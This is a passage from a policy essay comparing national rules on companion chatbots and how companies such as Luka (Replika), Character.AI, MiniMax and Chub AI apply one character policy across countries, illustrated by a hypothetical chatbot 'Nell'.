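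China bans inducing dependence even in adults, while Japan does not appear to have any rule on companion chatbots, although these attitudes would suggest permissive laws in both countries. The argument that people who bond easily with chatbots need more protection could explain China's ban, but not Japan's apparent lack of a rule.

In an older study, Bartneck and colleagues (2007) gave 467 people in seven countries a questionnaire on negative attitudes towards robots. The Americans were the most positive, and the Japanese were not especially positive. Robots in 2007 were very different from Nell, but the result is a reason not to rely on the stereotype that Japanese people love robots.

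In Gallup's survey, young Australians rated their AI companions far more highly than young Poles did, yet neither country's law clearly forbids Nell from doing any of the four things with an adult.

#### Romance and the dead

Comparable national figures on romance with AI are hard to find. Folk and colleagues asked about social connection in general, and a person may accept a chatbot as a friend but object to it as a girlfriend. The laws are fairly uniform. China forbids chatbot romance with minors, New York and California soon will, and the EU probably would. All of them let adults have a virtual partner.

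Comparable surveys about simulating dead relatives are also scarce, but a change to China's draft rules offers some evidence. Officials dropped the draft's ban on simulating an older user's relatives, so the widower may talk to a Nell who speaks like his late wife. Chinese beliefs about the dead can hardly have changed in the four months between the two texts, so officials probably dropped the ban for a more ordinary reason, such as objections from companies or concern for lonely old people.

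#### Care of the old by machines

In the best-known survey on robots in care, a Eurobarometer poll published in 2012, 60% of people in the EU said that robots should be banned from caring for children, older people and people with disabilities. The EU has never enacted such a ban, and its proposal on companion chatbots would not apply to anyone over 18. The poll is old, and many respondents may have imagined a machine lifting someone out of bed rather than a chatbot. Even so, it suggests that strong public objection does not always lead to a law.

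Chinese policy favours using machines to keep older people company, and China Daily reports official support for "well-aligned use" in their care. The number of older people who live apart from their children explains this at least as well as Chinese culture does.

#### Family authority over teenagers

Politicians with little else in common invoke the role of parents. Commission President von der Leyen said, "We in Europe believe that parents bring up our kids" (The Parliament Magazine, *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban*). In Washington, Ambrose argues that the response to worries about children's attachment to chatbots should start with parents, and praises the CHATBOT Act, from Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Brian Schatz, for letting parents adjust a child's settings. China's minor mode also gives guardians a say.

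A 15-year-old in China needs no parent's consent to use a companion chatbot that is not a virtual partner or relative. The CHATBOT Act would require parental consent for an American of the same age to use any AI chatbot, according to Jones and Wirz in *AI chatbot regulatory developments*. These rules contradict the usual assumption that Chinese families have more authority. The EU proposal would require tools that let parents control younger children's access, and Galissaire singles out under-13s.

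It is also unclear how much of this authority parents can use. Only 32% of the French parents in the YouGov survey felt sufficiently supported in guiding their children's use of generative AI, and 42% said they got no support. Galissaire concludes that the main responsibility should stay with the companies that design the systems.

Opinion within a country can be as divided as opinion between countries. In *I don't Want You to Die*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed 72 Americans a video of children distressed that the maker of Moxie, a companion robot, was shutting it down. Participants most often held the company responsible, but their reasoning varied with their politics and whether they had children. They split almost evenly on whether the service should have to continue. The sample is far too small to measure national opinion, but it suggests there may be no single American attitude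 on questions like this.

### Japan's voluntary approach

Japan's Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. Yang and colleagues note that the Act puts innovation first and relies on voluntary compliance. It lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and give companies guidance, but it sets no fines. All four of Nell's behaviours therefore appear legal in Japan for all three users, subject to general privacy and consumer protection laws.

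One of those general laws, Japan's Consumer Contract Act, fits a companion persona surprisingly well. It covers "date sales", in which a seller feigns romance to close a deal. Inexperienced customers can cancel the contract if they had fallen for the seller and wrongly believed the feeling was mutual, and the seller knew this and warned them that the relationship would end without a purchase. If Nell told the 25-year-old man that she would be gone unless he upgraded, she would be doing much the same.

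He might still lose. He knows Nell is software, so he may never have believed she loved him, and a court would have to decide whether a persona can count as the person making the sale. The provision also wouldn't help someone who simply spends every evening with her. But it gives an adult a remedy against a specific abuse of affection without requiring anyone to define emotional dependence.

Japan's voluntary guidance avoids the abrupt closures that followed China's rule, because companies that don't fear a penalty have no reason to shut down their personas. But guidance works mainly on companies with a reputation to protect. A small app that makes its money by having personas plead with users not to leave can ignore it. Nobody appears to have compared dependence among users in Japan and in a country with binding rules, so it is not known whether the voluntary approach leaves Japanese users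 worse off.

### Tragedies, state capacity, industry and free speech

Attitudes explain little of why countries' rules differ, so other causes must matter. Recent tragedies explain much of the timing. American legislators cite the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* introduces the Chinese draft with the case of a teenager who became addicted to a chatbot and harmed herself. Jones and Wirz list 15 American states with chatbot laws, among them California, Idaho, New York and Utah. These states' politics differ so much that shared alarm is a more likely explanation for their laws than shared culture.

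Tragedies explain the laws' contents less well. They fit the crisis protocols, but the first widely reported death was in Belgium, which does not appear to have passed its own companion chatbot law. Harm to children also does not explain why China's rule covers contented adults.

State capacity affects which rules a government can adopt. China can demand a safety assessment before launch and link accounts to national identity numbers, which few other governments could do quickly. Japan also has a capable state but has not done this, so capacity alone does not determine which rules a government adopts.

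Industrial policy explains a surprising amount about China's rules, even though China has the broadest ban. Dong and Wang note that a 2025 policy from China's State Council called for faster development of companion applications. Just Security cites an estimate that the Chinese market was worth 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, in 2025. A government that wants this industry to grow would be inclined to loosen a strict draft, as Beijing did between December and April. Industrial policy is a weaker explanation for the ban on inducing dependence, because that ban threatens the habitual use that brings in revenue. Officials may have judged that the industry would grow faster without scandals, but that is a guess.

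The theory also predicts that governments will be stricter with foreign companies. The EU's plans partly fit, since most of the social media platforms they would affect are American, according to The Parliament Magazine. California does not fit, because it has passed two companion chatbot laws even though OpenAI, Anthropic and Luka are based there.

Free-speech law best explains why American states restrict a persona's behaviour towards children but mostly require only notices and crisis protocols for adults. The bill published by the Senate Judiciary Committee states that protecting children from unaccountable companions is "a compelling governmental interest". American courts use that phrase when they decide whether a government may restrict protected speech, so the drafters were evidently preparing for a lawsuit. In Virginia, the *Supplementary Report* (2026) from JCOTS, the legislature's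 technology commission, recommends laws that address design features rather than content. Judge Conway relied on much the same distinction when she let the Garcia lawsuit proceed.

Free-speech protections explain less outside the United States. The First Amendment limits what American states can do for the 25-year-old man, but governments without that limit have mostly done no more for him. Australia has no general constitutional right to free speech, yet it restricts Nell less than California soon will. Canada's constitution does protect expression, but its government has still proposed a rule on manipulative attachment that would cover adults.

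Existing institutions probably explain more of the differences in the table than any of these. Italy's privacy regulator treated Replika as a data protection problem. Australia covered companion chatbots under a code about restricted material, and China's minor mode resembles the one it already imposed on video games. Officials already had these tools and could use them quickly. But existing tools cannot explain China's decision to protect adults from dependence, which its earlier AI rules did not require. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the draft as a significant expansion, well beyond the content controls that had shaped those rules.

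## How companies set one character policy across borders

Nell's provider could obey almost every country's law by following the strictest one everywhere, but it may not want to stop Nell from saying "I missed you" to users worldwide. This decision is part of its character policy, the rules on how its chatbot may present itself and relate to users, including affection, romance, memory and farewells. How much the policy can differ between Milan and Shanghai depends largely on which part of the product implements each rule.

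### Where a character policy takes effect

| Part of the product | What it controls in Nell | How easily it varies by country |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Her general warmth and her tendency to agree | Hard, because every version needs its own tests |
| System prompt | Her role and what she may claim to feel | Easy to change, but the model sometimes ignores it |
| Output filters | Replies that software blocks or replaces | Easy, but filters are crude |
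| Product features | Memory, notifications, user-built personas, timers | Easy and fairly reliable |
| Account settings | Age group, country, parental controls | Easy if the company knows the user's age and location |

Training became more important as companies stopped writing their characters' lines. Most of Replika's emotional dialogue was originally scripted, but by 2023 the model generated 80 to 90% of the dialogue, according to The Decoder's *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings*. A company can delete a scripted line in one country, but a generated line is harder to isolate because it depends on everything the model has learned. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, says a model's behaviour comes from deliberate design decisions and how they generalise, sometimes in unintended ways.

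A provider could still keep several versions of a model. Kirk and colleagues made five for their trial, ranging from cold to very warm, so a company could offer a cooler version of its character in one country. Testing would be the main expense, because the company would have to check how each version responds to children and suicidal users, and repeat those checks after every update.

The system prompt is much cheaper to vary. The provider can add a sentence telling the model not to claim feelings when the user is a minor in New York, but models don't follow instructions perfectly. Suppose Nell has 100,000 conversations a day with New York minors and ignores the instruction in 100 of them (both figures are invented). If each lapse counted as a violation, which the statute leaves open, the maximum penalty from January 2027 would be $2.5 million a day.

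Filters catch some of what the prompt misses. Chai told eSafety that when it flags a user's message as inappropriate, it has a different model reply, one trained to tell the user so. But filters often block too much. After Replika introduced new filters in 2023, some users reported that the filters blocked relationship talk that wasn't erotic.

Companies can apply a local rule most reliably through product features. If the software never sends Nell a user's earlier chats, she cannot bring them up, regardless of her training. A rule about memory or timers is therefore much easier to apply in one country than a rule about tone.

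All of this requires the company to know which country each user is in. Companies usually infer this from the user's IP address, which a VPN can disguise.

### What the large AI companies have published

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for how its models behave, puts the company's own rules first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. Developers and users can override most of the guidelines within limits OpenAI sets. A start-up could therefore build a fairly affectionate persona on an OpenAI model and give it a different manner in each country. The start-up's own rules for the persona might not be public.

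ChatGPT itself is more reserved. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, OpenAI treats emotional reliance as a safety risk and trains the model to discourage exclusive attachment, and clinicians help define what is unhealthy. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that teenagers have different developmental needs from adults. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow verified adults to have erotic conversations, but the company later postponed the launch.

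Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows people to rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. Claude may give emotional support but should also show that it cares about the person having other support. It may play a persona, but it must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

Meta's internal standards once allowed its chatbots to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. The company removed those passages after Reuters asked about them in August 2025, and in January 2026 it announced that it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters across its apps. xAI, which built a romantic character into Grok, does not appear to publish detailed rules on affection or reliance.

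None of the four companies appears to publish different rules for different countries on chatbot affection or user reliance. Their rules vary mainly by age. The Model Spec allows local differences, but these may not override its firmer rules unless the law requires it. Companies make local exceptions more readily for content and age checks. In January 2026, for instance, xAI blocked Grok from making images of real people in revealing clothes in places where such images are illegal, and OpenAI introduced age prediction later in the EU than elsewhere.

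A company could have good reasons to apply the same standard of affection in every country. A ban on a type of image is easy to define, but to set national standards of affection, someone would have to decide how affectionate a chatbot should be in each country.

### One rule everywhere: Replika in 2023

The simplest strategy is to apply the strictest rule to users in every country. The best-documented worldwide restriction is Luka's removal of erotic role-play from Replika in early February 2023, although no law required it.

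Luka gave users no warning before personas that had flirted and exchanged sexual messages began answering "let's change the subject". Roughly half of users were in a romantic relationship with their Replika, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024). Only subscribers had access to erotic role-play, but users of the free version also complained that their companions' personalities had changed.

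Travis Butterworth, a 47-year-old leatherworker in Denver, had "married" a persona called Lily Rose in the app. In Prothom Alo's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, he described her after the update as "a shell of her former self". He felt isolated because he didn't know how to tell anyone he was grieving for her.

Luka partly reversed the change on 24 March. Anyone who had joined before 1 February could switch back to the earlier version, but new users could not. Eugenia Kuyda, the chief executive, wrote that the only way to make up for the loss was to give users "their partners back exactly the way they were". Luka also planned a separate app for romance.

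Kuyda said that a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched back, according to *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*. The figure is weak evidence that a small minority had made most of the complaints, because she gave it the day after announcing the option, when many users had probably not heard of it and others may already have left.

#### Whether Italy caused the change

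De Freitas and colleagues describe the removal as a response to the Garante's order of 2 February, which fits their date of 3 February for the update. The Garante had complained about sexually inappropriate replies to minors, and Luka faced a possible fine of €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. On 31 March, Luka asked the authority to lift the block and listed its new limits on sexual conversation among the steps it had taken, according to the Garante.

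Kuyda told Reuters that neither the Italian order nor investors had prompted the decision, and The Decoder reported her saying that Luka had been working on the filters long before the ruling. Luka had considered limiting romantic conversation years earlier, but users convinced the company that these conversations helped with loneliness. Character.AI, which faced no Italian order, also removed pornographic content around this time.

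The evidence on both sides has weaknesses. Luka had good reason to show the Garante anything that looked like compliance, whatever its original purpose. Kuyda's denial also served the company's interests, because it presented the change as a matter of principle. The strongest point against a direct legal cause is that the order applied only in Italy, where Luka had blocked the whole app, so removing role-play for users elsewhere did nothing to comply with it.

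The order preceded the change, or at least most of it, but nobody has shown that it caused the change. It may have sped up a decision Luka was already close to making. The Replika case therefore doesn't prove that one national regulator can change a chatbot's character worldwide.

Luka later offered Italy a local rule. In June 2023 it promised the Garante that once the service reopened, users in Italy would have a free version and a paid version that was romantic but not sexual. The payment card would serve as an extra age check. Long-standing users elsewhere could keep the erotic version.

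#### What researchers learned about the grief

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to 141 a day after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. Many of the posts that seemed joyful were ironic, nostalgic or about ways around the filter. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321.

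Posts that mentioned mental-health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) presents this fivefold rise in share alongside the claim that the research gave the first causal evidence of harm. But the causal evidence comes from a different part of the research, and De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that the Reddit data cannot establish cause. Negative posts did not rise similarly in the same weeks of 2022 or after a later Replika update, so something unusual clearly happened in February 2023. But the Italian block and the press coverage also happened then, and people who post on a forum are not typical users.

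The causal evidence comes from experiments in which people imagined an update. In one, 320 users of AI companions rated on a 100-point scale how much they would mourn. Those told that their companion had turned cold averaged 51, and those told that nothing had changed averaged 8. When users could restore the old companion, the average for a cold companion fell to 39. This supports Luka's decision to let users go back, but it also suggests that doing so undoes only part of the harm.

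Companies can evidently upset attached users even with changes that don't make the product technically worse. In another experiment, people imagined that their companion could now talk to more than 8,000 users at once and was deeply in love with over 600 of them. They rated the app as more capable, but their average mourning score was 40, compared with 14 for people whose companion stayed the same.

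Imagined losses may differ from real ones, and the research does not show how long the grief lasted. It is still decent evidence that changing a character policy can itself harm people. A regulator or company that considers only the risks of the old persona will miss this harm.

### A global minimum with local additions: Character.AI

Character.AI set the same minimum rules everywhere and added checks in particular places. On 29 October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats with its characters (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The rule took effect on 25 November and was stricter than California's SB 243, signed in October, which allows minors to use companion chatbots.

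Teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters, according to eSafety. In early 2026 the company added age checks for Australian users, which eSafety considered a positive development. The company's rule for teenagers already applied in Australia, but the checks gave it a better chance of identifying them.

The ban hurt Character.AI less than it might have. *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* reports that the company had about 20 million monthly users, fewer than 10% of whom gave an age under 18. That is under 2 million declared minors, not counting children who lied about their age. Chief executive Karandeep Anand said earlier protections had already driven away much of the teenage audience and that he expected to lose more, according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*.

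A global minimum standard protects children in countries whose governments have not acted. It also means the company does not have to write different rules on teenage romance for each country. But a child in a country without reliable age checks can claim to be 25, so the same rule may protect children less there than elsewhere.

### Separate products: Xingye and Talkie

The Chinese company MiniMax runs two character apps, Xingye for users in China and Talkie for users abroad. It can give each app its own characters, filters and account rules. Because China's rule on companion chatbots does not protect users abroad, MiniMax can change Xingye to satisfy Chinese officials and leave Talkie as it is.

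MiniMax has a strong commercial reason to keep the apps separate. In the first nine months of 2025, over 70% of its revenue from all products, including video tools, came from outside mainland China, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut*. Applying China's political bans everywhere would restrict the customers who bring in most of that revenue.

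The separation is incomplete, though. MiniMax's listing prospectus groups "Talkie/Xingye" as one product line that runs on the company's own models, so China's limits on training data may also affect Talkie's users. The prospectus does not show whether both apps use identical versions of those models.

Separate products are expensive because each one needs its own moderators, tests and legal advice. They can also let a company reserve its safest design for the country with the strictest regulator. A direct comparison of how MiniMax's two apps treat the same user could show whether it does this, but no such study appears to exist.

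### Leaving a market: Chub AI

Chub AI blocked Australia rather than change its service there. Blocking the country was cheap for a small company. Chub AI had no trust and safety staff, so it would have had to hire people or buy a safety system to comply, and only 0.4% of Australian children surveyed by eSafety had ever used it. A company with many subscribers in a country could easily lose more income by leaving than it would spend on compliance.

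Adults lose the most when a service leaves a country, as they did when Luka blocked users in Italy. A company can also withdraw only one feature, as Doubao and Qwen did when they closed user-built personas in China, but to someone who has spent two years with a persona, losing that feature may feel much like losing the whole service.

| Strategy | Cost to the company | Legal risk | Effect on users |
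|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest rule everywhere | One version to test; lost customers where the law is looser | Low, except where laws conflict | Equal protection; adults lose lawful features |
| Global minimum with local additions | Several settings to test and update | Low if age and location are right | Protection above the minimum depends on country |
| Separate products | Two or more services to run | Low in each market, unless a shared model causes trouble | Very different treatment is possible |
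| Leaving a market | Lost income there; little work | Low, though VPN users remain | Attached users lose the persona altogether |

The second strategy looks best for most companion chatbot companies. Its cost stays manageable if the company implements local rules through features and account settings and leaves the model unchanged. A company with three employees may reasonably prefer the first strategy.

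### Deciding whether Nell may say "I missed you"

Suppose the provider of Nell, a companion chatbot, has to choose how she will greet returning users in New York, Shanghai and Sydney starting in January 2027. Her users in each city include 15-year-olds and adults. In Shanghai, the provider has already stopped her from playing a minor's girlfriend.

New York's new law forbids the chatbot from saying the sentence to minors. The provider first considers replacing it with a question about something the user mentioned last time, such as "Welcome back. How did the exam go?" This works in Shanghai but probably breaks New York's limit on memory, so minors there get only "Welcome back."

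Adults in New York hear the original sentence if they pass an age check and the minors' greeting if they decline the check. In Sydney the sentence is lawful for everyone, but the provider decides that a 15-year-old doesn't need to hear it and uses the question about his exam instead.

Adults in Shanghai are the hardest case. Saying "I missed you" once is unlikely to count as inducing emotional dependence, but saying it every evening to someone who chats for five hours might. Allowing the sentence but withdrawing it when a user's hours rise would be a poor design, because Nell would turn colder just as the user came to rely on her most. Because the whole service is at stake, the provider chooses the remembered question for every adult in China.

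| User | Greeting |
|---|---|
| New York, minor or unverified | "Welcome back." |
| New York, verified adult | "I missed you." |
| Shanghai, any age | "Welcome back. How did the exam go?" |
| Sydney, 15 | "Welcome back. How did the exam go?" |
| Sydney, adult | "I missed you." |

Three greetings cover all of these users. The provider can write them as fixed text, so the first line of each conversation is completely reliable. The next reply is harder to control because the model generates it. If the boy in New York types "Did you miss me?", the provider has to rely on its system prompt and filters.

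A 25-year-old man in Shanghai who has heard Nell say "I missed you" for two years will also notice when she stops. The Replika research suggests he may feel she has been replaced. The provider can't safely offer him the old version, but it can tell him about the change in advance, explain that the company made it, and phase the sentence out over some weeks. It should not have Nell explain the change, because an apology from her would probably imply the feelings she is supposed to stop claiming.

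### Whose idea of intimacy

A single policy usually reflects the assumptions of the place where the company wrote it. Kuyda said she wanted to draw the line at "PG-13 romance". Luka applied this idea, which comes from an American film rating, to adults worldwide, including in countries where people are more relaxed about sex and more worried about other things. A company could just as easily export the views of a stricter culture.

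The evidence for a universal standard also comes from only a few countries. The main trials recruited British and American adults. Fraser and colleagues warn that their comparison of laws covers a few jurisdictions in the Global North and may not apply elsewhere. A rule that suits lonely people in Britain might suit those in the Philippines badly, and nobody yet knows whether it would.

Defenders of a single policy can answer that local policies follow law much more closely than culture. Luka promised Italy a Replika without sexual content in response to an Italian regulator blocking the app, rather than any change in Italian attitudes toward sex. A country may lack a companion law because its people are content without one, or because its regulator has few staff and other priorities. A company that relaxes its safeguards there therefore has little basis for claiming that it is respecting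 local values.

The case for using one policy in every country is persuasive for safeguards that hardly anyone would refuse. A companion chatbot should let users say goodnight without making them feel guilty, help them get support if they are suicidal, and answer truthfully when they sincerely ask whether it is human. It should also refuse sexual role-play with children. None of these rules depends on a contested idea of what love should be like, and a company that can follow them in California can also do so in Kenya.

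The reply is weaker on affection between Nell and an adult. People within one country disagree about this at least as much as people in different countries do, so a single setting for each country will suit many users badly. The provider could instead let adults choose how affectionate Nell is, starting from a moderate default. This would respect the preferences of a devout user in Texas and a permissive one in Jakarta better than any rule based on their IP addresses.

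If users can choose how warm Nell is, the people most at risk may choose the warmest setting. Some participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, so wanting a warmer Nell is imperfect evidence that she is good for someone. The company also profits from the choice, a conflict of interest it could reduce by keeping the warmest setting out of its advertising and never offering it as a paid upgrade during an emotional conversation.

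Users in a country without a companion law have no vote on the standard a company applies to them, whether it comes from California or the company writes one for their country. Publishing the character policy for each market would at least let them see how Nell treats people elsewhere. The company should also have to explain differences between markets, such as protecting teenagers in Australia but not in Nigeria.
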